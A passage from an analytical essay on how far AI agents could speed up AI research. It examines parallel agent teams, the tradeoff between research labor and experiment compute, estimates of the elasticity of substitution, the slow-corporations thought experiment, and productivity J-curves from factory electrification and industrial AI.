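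At the other extreme, N^λ has no upper limit, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. Improving that technology can raise the limit, but Trammell says that how quickly this happens has "barely been studied".

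### What is different about AI agents?

AI agents avoid much of the training time that slows projects under Brooks's law. A new copy starts with the same abilities as the others and can read the same code and experiment logs within minutes. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

Identical copies of an AI tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so they can duplicate each other's work instead of making separate discoveries. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes while working on a piece of software. Within 13 minutes, two of them each built the same two features, and the second versions didn't improve the best score. After the first duplication, one agent posted a note saying what it would work on next, but this could help only if the other agent reread the right note.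 The agents could see each other's finished work but couldn't reliably see what the others were about to try.

Assigning different roles seems to help more than sharing findings. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways to organize agents that try to make GPU programs run faster. Agents with shared findings and specialized roles produced programs that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from agents that only shared findings. Since 33.9% is more than 27.5%, sharing without roles must have done worse than no sharing in at least one case.

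### When does a team of agents beat one agent?

The best-controlled comparison of single AI agents and teams of them, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with the same compute budget for each. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, the best teams scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower scores once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks.

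Because the budget was fixed, each added agent left less compute for the others. The results therefore apply to dividing a given amount of compute, and a lab that adds agents on top of what it already runs could do better. The models are also from 2025, and the fitted formula explains only 37% of the variation in performance.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, in which a CEO agent hires up to eight specialists. On difficult mathematical proofs, a full company scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. But much of the gain came from using more compute. When a single agent could write as much text as the whole company, it recovered about four fifths of the average gain across benchmarks. The company had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. If nine agents are three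 times as fast as one, λ is 0.5, the same as AI Futures' guess. However, these results come from one mid-sized model on benchmark tasks, and companies showed no gain on the coding benchmarks.

These companies were also slow to start. On one set of long tasks, teams fell behind the single agent while they hired and planned, then overtook it after about 24 minutes. Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. If all agents had talked to each other, that share would have grown in proportion to the number of specialists, reaching 96% with eight. In a strict hierarchy it would have reached only 21%, so the agents' actual coordination was much closer to that of a hierarchy.

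Zarov and colleagues also found that lines of code grew with the number of specialists to the power 0.41. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed target, which need only a limited amount of code. These exponents reflect the quantity of code rather than its value, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of λ. They also leave out the CEO, so this method would give an exponent of only about 0.73 even if output were exactly proportional to the whole company's size.

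Tests on research-like tasks are less consistent. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel improved the result on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them. It made no difference on the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model. On the task with the 21% gain, the four agents improved by only another 1.2% over the second half of their budget. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents, so going from 10 to 20 agents helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. But the formula has diminishing returns built in, so a good fit is only weak evidence for them.

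Parallel work helps most when agents can test different ideas without waiting for each other. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own physical robot to experiment on and could copy successful methods from the others. Adding agent-robot pairs greatly shortened the time it took to find a method that usually worked. Mathematics may suit parallel work even better, because agents don't have to wait for a robot or a training run. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Very large teams can therefore succeed, but we can't tell from this result how much longer a thousand agents would have taken.

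### Nobody checks the whole

Teams of agents can also produce worse work because each agent looks after only its own part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to one agent and to a team with a project manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it was impossible to do both.

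With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's programs caught a 59-percentage-point smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem when they noticed it. These three differences in behavior accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams across models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and the differences in behavior explained less of the gap.

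The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Giving agents a group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Kim and colleagues also found that central checking helps. Errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents but 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator.

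Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on conflicts between safety and cost rather than on research. Still, the same habit could waste a lab's compute. Every part of a training program can pass its own tests while the whole program trains on the wrong data, and if no agent runs the program from end to end, the lab may find the error only after the full training run.

### The novelty bottleneck

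People still have to direct the agents. Suppose an agent's task takes two hours and needs 20 minutes of a researcher's attention to write instructions and to check and merge the result. The researcher can keep at most six agents busy. If a better model finishes the same task in one hour but needs just as much attention, the researcher can keep only three busy. The agents complete a total of three tasks an hour in both cases.

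Liang's "novelty bottleneck" model, in which human effort grows in proportion to the job, gives a formula for this limit. It treats a job as E decisions, of which a fraction ν are new, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants. The human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing up the work. Take a job with 1,000 decisions, 30% of them new, where the c terms add up to 0.1. It needs 400 units of human effort. Perfectly reliable agents would reduce this to 300, but no further, because someone still has to make the new decisions.

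The model is most convincing when a person's preferences only become clear during the work. It fits less well if one instruction can settle hundreds of decisions, or if the goal is simple and a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a faster GPU program. Liang accepts both exceptions. ν can also change, because fewer decisions will need a person if AI systems get better at choosing experiments.

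### Are smaller teams the answer?

If each person gets more done with AI, a lab could give a project to fewer people and save on coordination. Liang models the time a project takes with n people as

T = cE/n + βn + γτn

The first term is the human work, shared among n people. The second is the effort of keeping up with colleagues, and the third is the effort of merging their output, which grows with τ, the factor by which AI multiplies each person's output. The table uses Liang's numbers for a job of 5,000 decisions. The last column applies the same formula to a team that stays at 100 people.

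| AI's effect on each person's output | Best team size | Time with the best team | Time with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2x | 60 | 84 | 95 |
| 5x | 32 | 63 | 110 |
| 10x | 18 | 55 | 155 |

In this model, a tenfold gain per person makes the project only 1.8 times as fast, and a lab that keeps its old team ends up slower than before. Liang calls this an "AI-era Brooks's Law". But the overheads are invented, and the merging overhead is zero in the row without AI, which exaggerates the contrast. If the merging overhead were zero in every row, the best team at 10x would be 32 people, and the project would go 3.2 times as fast. A lab might also use the extra capacity for a larger project, which would justify a larger team.

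The exponent λ gives a simpler estimate. If a team has a third as many people but each works three times as fast, its output changes by a factor of 3^(1−λ), which is 1.7 at λ = 0.5. So ten people at triple speed would get 1.7 times as much done as thirty at normal speed. The estimate holds only if each person's serial speedup is still three after counting the time they spend directing their agents.

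There doesn't seem to be good evidence yet on whether labs achieve such savings. A smaller team has fewer people to notice mistakes, and copies of one model are a poor replacement for colleagues who think differently. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr". The lab also has to find work for the other twenty people. If it gives them two more projects, all three teams will need chips for their experiments.

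## How much does limited computing power for experiments hold researchers back?

If researchers work twice as fast, they have twice as many ideas to test, and nearly every test needs chips. Forecasters disagree about how much a lab gains from faster researchers if it doesn't also get more chips.

### Why thinking harder isn't enough

No theory reliably predicts whether a change in training will make a model better, so a lab has to train some models to find out. For example, showing a model the hardest documents last could help, because by then it has learned enough to use them, but it could also hurt, because the model might forget simpler material.

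Experiments on small models can mislead researchers about how well a method works at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with training compute. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A lab that tested it only at the smaller size might well drop it.

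Davidson thinks this matters less than it first appears, because labs probably compare each year's methods with those of the year before, when training runs were only a few times smaller. In another made-up example, a year of new methods improves efficiency 3.3x at the new, larger scale and 2.5x at the old one. So a lab whose training runs stopped growing would keep most of its software progress. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real numbers.

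Extra researchers also can't shorten large tests. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. More chips can make each step faster, but only up to a point. In the earlier schedule for testing the reordered documents, the two training runs took 20 of the 29 days that remained after coding became ten times as fast. The lab could avoid one of those waits by guessing what the follow-up test would be and running both tests at once, but that would use more chips.

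### A rule for combining labor and compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes a simple rule:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labor here means the serial speed at which staff work. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the rule gives the pace relative to some starting point.

The exponents add up to 1 because progress would go twice as fast if everyone at a lab worked twice as fast and the lab also had twice the experiment compute. The lab would then fit two months of research into one. This ignores that ideas get harder to find as research goes on, and that twice as many chips aren't quite as good as chips that run twice as fast, though Greenblatt doesn't think the chip difference matters much.

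The rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, so its elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Greenblatt thinks this is closer to the truth than a function in which labor and compute are strong complements, at least for increases of less than about 30x. The exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 are guesses, and Greenblatt also finds a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible.

With four times the labor and the same compute, software progress is 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast. The next table also converts this into overall progress, using Greenblatt's estimate that software accounts for two thirds of normal progress.

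| Exponent on labor | Software progress with 4x labor | Overall progress with 4x labor | Labor speedup needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.14x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

Anthropic seems to have assumed a much lower exponent in April 2026. It wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which its staff survey had put at about 4x. If the survey measured serial speed, doubling progress would take about a 40x speedup, which implies a labor exponent of only about 0.25. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this but acknowledges that the survey may not have measured anything so precise.

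### Separating research taste from coding

Greenblatt's rule treats all of a researcher's work as one input. The AI Futures Model, the forecasting model from AI Futures, separates coding from research taste:

research effort = research taste × experiments completed

The number of experiments depends on coding labor and experiment compute, which the model combines into one quantity. Taste determines how much the lab learns from each experiment.

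Suppose coding labor and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and are not the model's own. If AI makes coding labor ten times as productive, the lab completes 1.82 times as many experiments. Even unlimited coding labor could only double the number. But if AI also makes each experiment 1.5 times as valuable, research effort rises 2.7-fold, and the limit rises from twofold to threefold.

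A shortage of chips reduces the value of faster coding but not of better research taste. AI Futures expects further improvements in coding to matter less and less as compute runs short. In its fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone can make each doubling of AI capabilities come sooner than the last.

Greenblatt describes the 0.55 rule as basically a simplified version of this model with somewhat different constants. As Greenblatt understands it, doubling overall progress would take a serial speedup of around 8x according to AI Futures, compared with 5.3x under the simpler rule.

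### Attempts to measure σ

Like σ between coding and other work, σ between labor and compute matters most for large speedups. The following table keeps experiment compute fixed and labor's weight at 0.55.

| σ | Software progress with 4x labor | With 40x labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 0.8 | 2.0x | 5.0x | 24x |
| 1 | 2.1x | 7.6x | no limit |
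| 2.58 | 2.5x | 17x | no limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is at least 0.5, a 4x labor speedup makes software progress about twice as fast. With a 40x labor speedup, the predicted rate of progress depends heavily on σ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the main attempt to estimate σ from data, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company buys the mix of staff and compute that produces its research most cheaply. If so, when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company will use about σ% more compute per employee. They therefore estimate σ as the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of this relative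 wage.

This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labor and compute good substitutes. But experiments near the size of the best current model take more compute every year, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could run with its compute. That version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

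A simple example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay the same while each operation of compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a lab responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. Compute per employee has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the best models have also grown 100-fold. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and the lab still runs the same number per employee. Measured in full-size experiments, σ is 0, because the ratio of experiments to employees stayed the same despite the change in price.

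The first version is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, rather than from ones near the size of the best models. The data aren't enough to settle this, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim they are.

Both estimates also rest on some weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. They warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" as a result. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

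The first estimate also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and the margin of error easily includes 1. With a different way of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would mean that labor and compute are complements and that the gain from extra labor has a ceiling. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

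Newer work hasn't replaced these estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* includes experiment compute as a possible bottleneck and cites Whitfill and Wu for the idea that it may be a strong complement to AI capabilities. It seems best to treat σ as unknown, with values near 0 and values above 1 both still possible.

### What labs spend on people and chips

You can also estimate the exponents from how labs divide their research budgets. If Greenblatt's rule is right and a lab spends its budget well, you might expect 55% to go to staff and 45% to experiment compute.

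Labs publish little about how they split research spending between staff and compute for experiments, but they clearly spend a lot on compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Suppose a quarter of it, $10 billion a year, went to experiments. Research staff would then have to cost about $12 billion a year to make up 55% of the research budget, which is 6,000 people at $2 million each. If they cost much less, the exponent on labor would seem to be too high.

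But the rule's labor exponent of 0.55 applies to serial speed, meaning how fast each researcher works, and hiring only adds researchers. If parallel labor has an exponent λ of 0.5, as AI Futures assumes, then doubling the staff helps only as much as making each researcher work 1.4 times as fast, and the exponent on headcount is 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. A lab following the rule would then spend 38% of its research budget on staff, or about $6 billion in this example. So a lab could spend more on chips than on people even if serial speed mattered more than chips.

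A growing supply of chips also makes the limit less severe than calculations with fixed compute suggest. Tadepalli points out that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute. If labor and compute both rise fourfold, Greenblatt's rule gives four times the software progress instead of 2.14 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. How much of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from compute is disputed, but the company is still buying chips very quickly, so the finding is weak evidence about labs that aren't.

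### What researchers expected

The five researchers in Forethought's 2024 interviews imagined each employee replaced by 30 fast-thinking AI copies. They also guessed how much faster AI progress as a whole would go. In this scenario, compute for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on extra chips.

| Researcher | Progress and how long it would take | Speedup | Gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible |
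|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.5x | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3x | More than from avoiding all bugs (1.5x to 2x) |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20x | 10x |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years | 10x | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 3x | 15% to 20% |

The gains in the last column apply to the experimental part of a project. Both researchers who saw little benefit in smaller experiments were among the three who expected overall speedups of 3.3x or less. The two who expected 10x or more thought smaller experiments would help enormously. Five people are far too few to prove anything, but the pattern suggests the disagreement is largely about how much a lab can learn from smaller experiments.

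For comparison, 30 copies at 30 times the speed are equivalent to a serial speedup of about 164x if λ is 0.5. Under Greenblatt's rule, software progress would then be 16.5 times as fast and overall progress about 11 times as fast, though this is well outside the range where Greenblatt trusts the rule. If σ is 0.5, overall progress would be only 1.8 times as fast, and the researchers' answers cover both overall figures.

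One researcher said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more labor wouldn't help enormously. But the researchers said that small experiments are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code. Faster coding should therefore help most with work that needs little compute, and a lab can shift toward such work. Examples include fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job, and finding better ways to prompt models. AI Futures leaves this kind of shift out of its model, and one of its forecasters expects the shift to make progress somewhat faster than the model predicts.

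The researchers disagreed about whether AI could choose experiments much better than people do. One thought competent researchers already choose close to optimally and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a lab that could recognize them in advance would gain a lot. Researchers 3 and 4 thought better design alone could make experimental work at least twice as fast, while researchers 1 and 5 put the speedup at 10% to 15%.

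### Slow corporations

People who expect large speedups often appeal to a thought experiment called "slow corporations", which compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above the median | Like a frontier lab's | All world-class |

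AutomatedCorp is an imaginary lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. NormalCorp resembles today's labs, and SlowCorp has so much less labor that it seems badly handicapped. NormalCorp would probably need a tenth of the time or less to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The increase in labor from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, or larger. So AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why more labor would stop helping just beyond what labs have today.

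We can test this by applying the earlier formulas to the companies. The calculation below uses a λ of 0.4, the harshest penalty for parallel work that the thought experiment's defenders consider, and ignores differences in staff quality.

| | Greenblatt's rule (σ = 1) | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| NormalCorp's progress compared with SlowCorp's | 12x | 53x |
| AutomatedCorp's progress compared with NormalCorp's | 20x | 2.2x |

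With Greenblatt's rule, the result is almost exactly what the argument predicts. But with a σ of 0.5, SlowCorp does even worse, and AutomatedCorp still gains very little. So it is consistent to agree that SlowCorp would do terribly but doubt that AutomatedCorp would do well. The thought experiment works only if the two steps are symmetric, which requires σ to be close to 1.

Labs choose how much to spend on people and on chips, so they should end up near the point where both limit them about equally. Labor added beyond that point would quickly run short of compute. Critics of this argument reply that labs can't choose freely, because they can't hire anyone who thinks 50 times as fast at any salary. They also point out that the compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so labs can't have stayed within a narrow range where neither input was the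 bottleneck.

The second reply is a strong argument against a low σ when compute is measured in raw terms. With a σ of 0.5 and a balanced starting mix, ten million times as much compute would have less than doubled the research pace of a given staff, which is hard to believe. The argument is much weaker if researchers need experiments near the size of the best models, because those models have grown enormously too. The thought experiment therefore raises the same question as Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

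The comparison may also exaggerate SlowCorp's disadvantage. A reader objected that a company with only a week couldn't complete a normal pretraining run, and that today's methods were developed for today's mix of researchers and compute. If the field had always had very few researchers and abundant compute, it would have automated far more of its testing and designed training runs that finish in a day. Such a SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it's hard to say by how much. AutomatedCorp would likewise have time to develop methods that suit a great deal of thinking and few experiments.

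Abundant AI labor seems more likely to bring a large gain than almost none, because researchers have ways to learn more from each unit of compute. But nothing here supports a figure as precise as 20x. Greenblatt's rule is a reasonable middle estimate for the labor speedups of a few times that people now debate at frontier labs, but it becomes much less reliable as the speedup grows.

### AI researchers use chips too

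The discussion so far has assumed that the extra labor uses no compute, but AI agents run on chips that a lab could use for experiments. Under the thought experiment's efficiency assumption, AutomatedCorp would need the equivalent of about two million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) just to run its researchers.

If a lab moves 20% of its experiment compute to coding agents, the loss of experiments alone slows software progress by about 10%, by Greenblatt's rule. To make up for this, the agents have to make researchers 1.2 times as productive. If the lab moves half of its experiment compute, they have to make researchers 1.76 times as productive. If they made researchers 4 times as productive, software progress would be 1.57 times as fast, compared with 2.14 times if the lab had kept all its compute for experiments.

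As software improves, agents need less compute to run, which leaves more for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* presents a model in which better technology lets the same chips do more research work and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't show how a lab should divide its chips between running agents and running experiments. That division is becoming easier to follow from outside because Anthropic now publishes measurements of how it allocates its compute.

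The total supply of computing power is also growing. You estimates that compute spending is rising about threefold a year at OpenAI and about fourfold at Anthropic. Some of that money pays for agents and some for experiments, so labs don't have to cut back on experiments to make researchers faster.

In December 2026, Kaplan said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that progress may keep accelerating as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

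By IT之家's account, McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. A lab can train its final model with a modest amount of compute and still need a great deal to discover the methods that made this possible.

Full-size tests are also more affordable when final training runs are modest. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A lab with $10 billion a year for experiments could pay for around 70 tests of that size, or thousands at a hundredth of that size. Buying more chips would let the lab run more full-size tests each year if its final training runs stayed the same size, but not if they grew as fast as its experiment budget.

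## Why can the gains from a new tool arrive late?

People need time to learn a new tool and reorganize their work around it. They can't spend that time on research, so a lab may slow down before it speeds up. The calculations so far leave out this transition, because they only compare a lab without AI tools to the same lab with them.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes this pattern for technologies that are useful almost everywhere, such as steam power, electricity and computers. Companies that adopt one have to train staff, redesign processes and often develop new products. This work creates value that national statistics mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and later rises above its true level, so its graph looks like the letter J.

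Take an imaginary company whose 100 employees each make one unit of goods a year.

1. Ten employees spend a year building an online ordering system. The company makes only 90 units, so its measured productivity falls by 10%.
2. If the system is worth what it cost, those ten employees produced ten units' worth of value. True output is still 100, and true productivity hasn't changed.
3. The next year, all 100 employees make goods again, and the new system helps them make 103 units. Measured productivity is now 3% higher than at the start.
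4. The extra three units come from an asset that the company paid for, just as if it had bought a machine. The statistics don't count the asset as an input, so they mistake its contribution for higher productivity.

For an economy that keeps investing, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

measured growth − true growth = u × (g_K − g_I)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used. Uncounted investment is a share u of output, the stock of uncounted assets grows at rate g_K, and investment in them grows at rate g_I. Suppose u is 10%. Early on, investment grows by 20% a year and the stock by 10%, so measured productivity growth is one percentage point too low. Later, investment grows by only 5% a year while the stock still grows by 10%, so measured growth is half a percentage point too high. When both grow at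 the same rate, the error disappears, even though the investment continues.

In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they include uncounted assets related to computer hardware and software.

In this theory, the early fall is partly an accounting error. But a lab that needs results this year still loses the time it spends reorganizing, and reorganizing can also destroy things that worked well.

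### How electricity changed factories

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a delayed gain. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that American factories probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883, but at first they just replaced the engine with a motor. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories used one motor for each group of machines, and eventually one for each machine.

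Without the shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order they were used, often in cheaper single-story buildings. They could also change one part of a factory without stopping the rest. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

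David and Wright attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked well enough that they weren't worth replacing. They credit the surge to changes in the labor market as well as to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended around the same time, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to other prices, which changed how factories hired and used workers.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) tested the effect on individual factories, using records of 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%, relative to mills that didn't. Fully electrified mills also gained more than those that still used some steam or water power, which supports the idea that reorganization mattered.

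However, Damron attributes the slow spread of electricity to the cost of adopting it. Mills that had already invested in water power were slower to switch than those with steam, and in other industries, factories with little capital or no hydropower plant nearby were less likely to have electricity. Damron estimates one average effect for all the years after adoption, which could hide a short early dip in performance. So electrification is good evidence that large gains can take decades and depend on reorganization, but weak evidence that adopters get worse before they get better.

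### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the main test for AI. It used a 2021 Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants and separate data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The manufacturers mostly used AI for tasks such as inspecting products and predicting when machines would need maintenance, and the surveys came before ChatGPT.

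The table shows how productivity differed for each additional standard deviation of AI use, a measure of how much more AI a plant or firm used than others did.

| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, adjusted for size, management, other technology and more | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | −1.9% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise in-house (about 3% of plants) | −44% |

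The 44% figure comes from comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers didn't. The plants that didn't report this barrier used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI, but their output per worker was about 6% lower. The method attributes that whole gap to the small difference in AI use, so the estimate would be far off if even part of the gap had another cause. McElheran and colleagues checked for other causes in several ways, and they don't consider 44% typical. A loss of 1% to 2% is a better guide to the average plant, although errors in measuring AI use probably make it too low.

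The plants also showed signs of disruption. Using more AI led to more half-finished goods in inventory, more industrial robots and fewer workers. Plants more than 25 years old suffered most of the productivity loss. They also dropped management practices that had worked well, such as having front-line workers review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices accounts for about half of the older plants' loss, though the estimate uses the same uncertain method as the 44% figure.

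Firms that were using AI by 2017 and survived until 2021 did better afterward. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an additional 0.8% over the four years, revenue by 0.5% and output per worker by 0.3%. Younger firms gained the most. In the fitted model, output per worker grows by an additional 2% or so for the youngest firms and 0.3% for a 25-year-old firm.

The average firm's recovery looks small compared with its loss. Productivity was 1.9% lower at first and then grew by an additional 0.3%, although the two estimates measure productivity differently. Even the 0.3% is probably too high, because firms that failed drop out of the data. McElheran and colleagues also don't know what year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say when the average adopter breaks even. Their results show that an early dip can happen, but machine vision in a factory is a poor guide to how large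 the dip would be for coding agents in a lab.

### What a research team has to rebuild

A lot of research code works only because the person who wrote it remembers which settings to change before each run. An AI agent needs written instructions and commands it can run without help. It also needs automatic tests, or a person has to find its mistakes. To let agents work on training methods, a team needs evaluations that measure what the team wants, because agents will otherwise improve the wrong thing. The team also has to decide which changes still need careful human review.

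Changes to code review can also cause a temporary slowdown. At the company that doubled its pull requests, careful review became much slower and then partly recovered. But by then people were reviewing a smaller share of the code, so it's unclear how much of the recovery came from better organization.

Suppose a team spends 20% of its time on rebuilding for six months and then works 1.5 times as fast as before. It loses 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 team-months of research during the rebuilding. After that, it gains half a team-month every month, so it recovers the loss in 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 months. That is 8.4 months after it started. If the team ends up only 1.1 times as fast, recovering the loss takes 12 months instead of 2.4.

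The measured speedup depends heavily on when it is measured. In the first six months, the team seems to be 20% slower. Over the first year, it does 1.15 times as much research as it would have done without AI, even though it is working 1.5 times as fast by the end of that year.

The dip can also be too small to notice. If the tool makes the team 1.2 times as fast from the first day, the team does 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times its old amount of research while it rebuilds, and someone might conclude that the tool does nothing. The team should compare rebuilding with using the tool as it is. By that comparison, rebuilding loses 0.24 team-months of research a month for six months and then gains 0.3 a month, so the team needs 4.8 months after the rebuild to make up the loss, instead of 2.4.

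If we measure output by counting code, the dip could even look like a rise. National statistics leave out most of the work of reorganizing, but rewriting old code and adding tests produce a lot of merged code. We therefore can't use the rapid growth of code output at Anthropic to work out how much time its staff spent on rebuilding.

### What if the rebuilding never ends?

Frontier labs release new models every few months, and a team may have to change its setup for each one. If the team in the example had to start again every eight months, it would spend six months at 0.8 times its old speed and two at 1.5 times. It would average 0.975 times its old speed, slightly slower than without AI. A setup has to last at least 8.4 months for the team to make up the work it lost in the first six.

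That case is harsh because it assumes that each new model makes the old setup useless. If the old setup keeps working while the team improves it, a team that always spends 20% of its time rebuilding still works at 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times its old speed. In general, a team that always spends a fraction f of its time rebuilding gains from AI only if the tool makes it more than 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is 1.25 times for f = 20%.

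Constant rebuilding matters less if each new model brings a large improvement. Suppose the speed the team could reach doubles every year. Losing 20% of it to rebuilding then puts the team only about four months behind.

Some of the work should also stay useful after the current model is replaced. Automatic tests describe what the code should do, so they remain useful with any model, but instructions that work around one model's weaknesses may be useless a few months later. If the next model will be able to handle messy code, it may be better to wait than to clean it up now. AI agents can also do some of the rebuilding, which shortens the dip.

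### Can a J-curve excuse any poor result?

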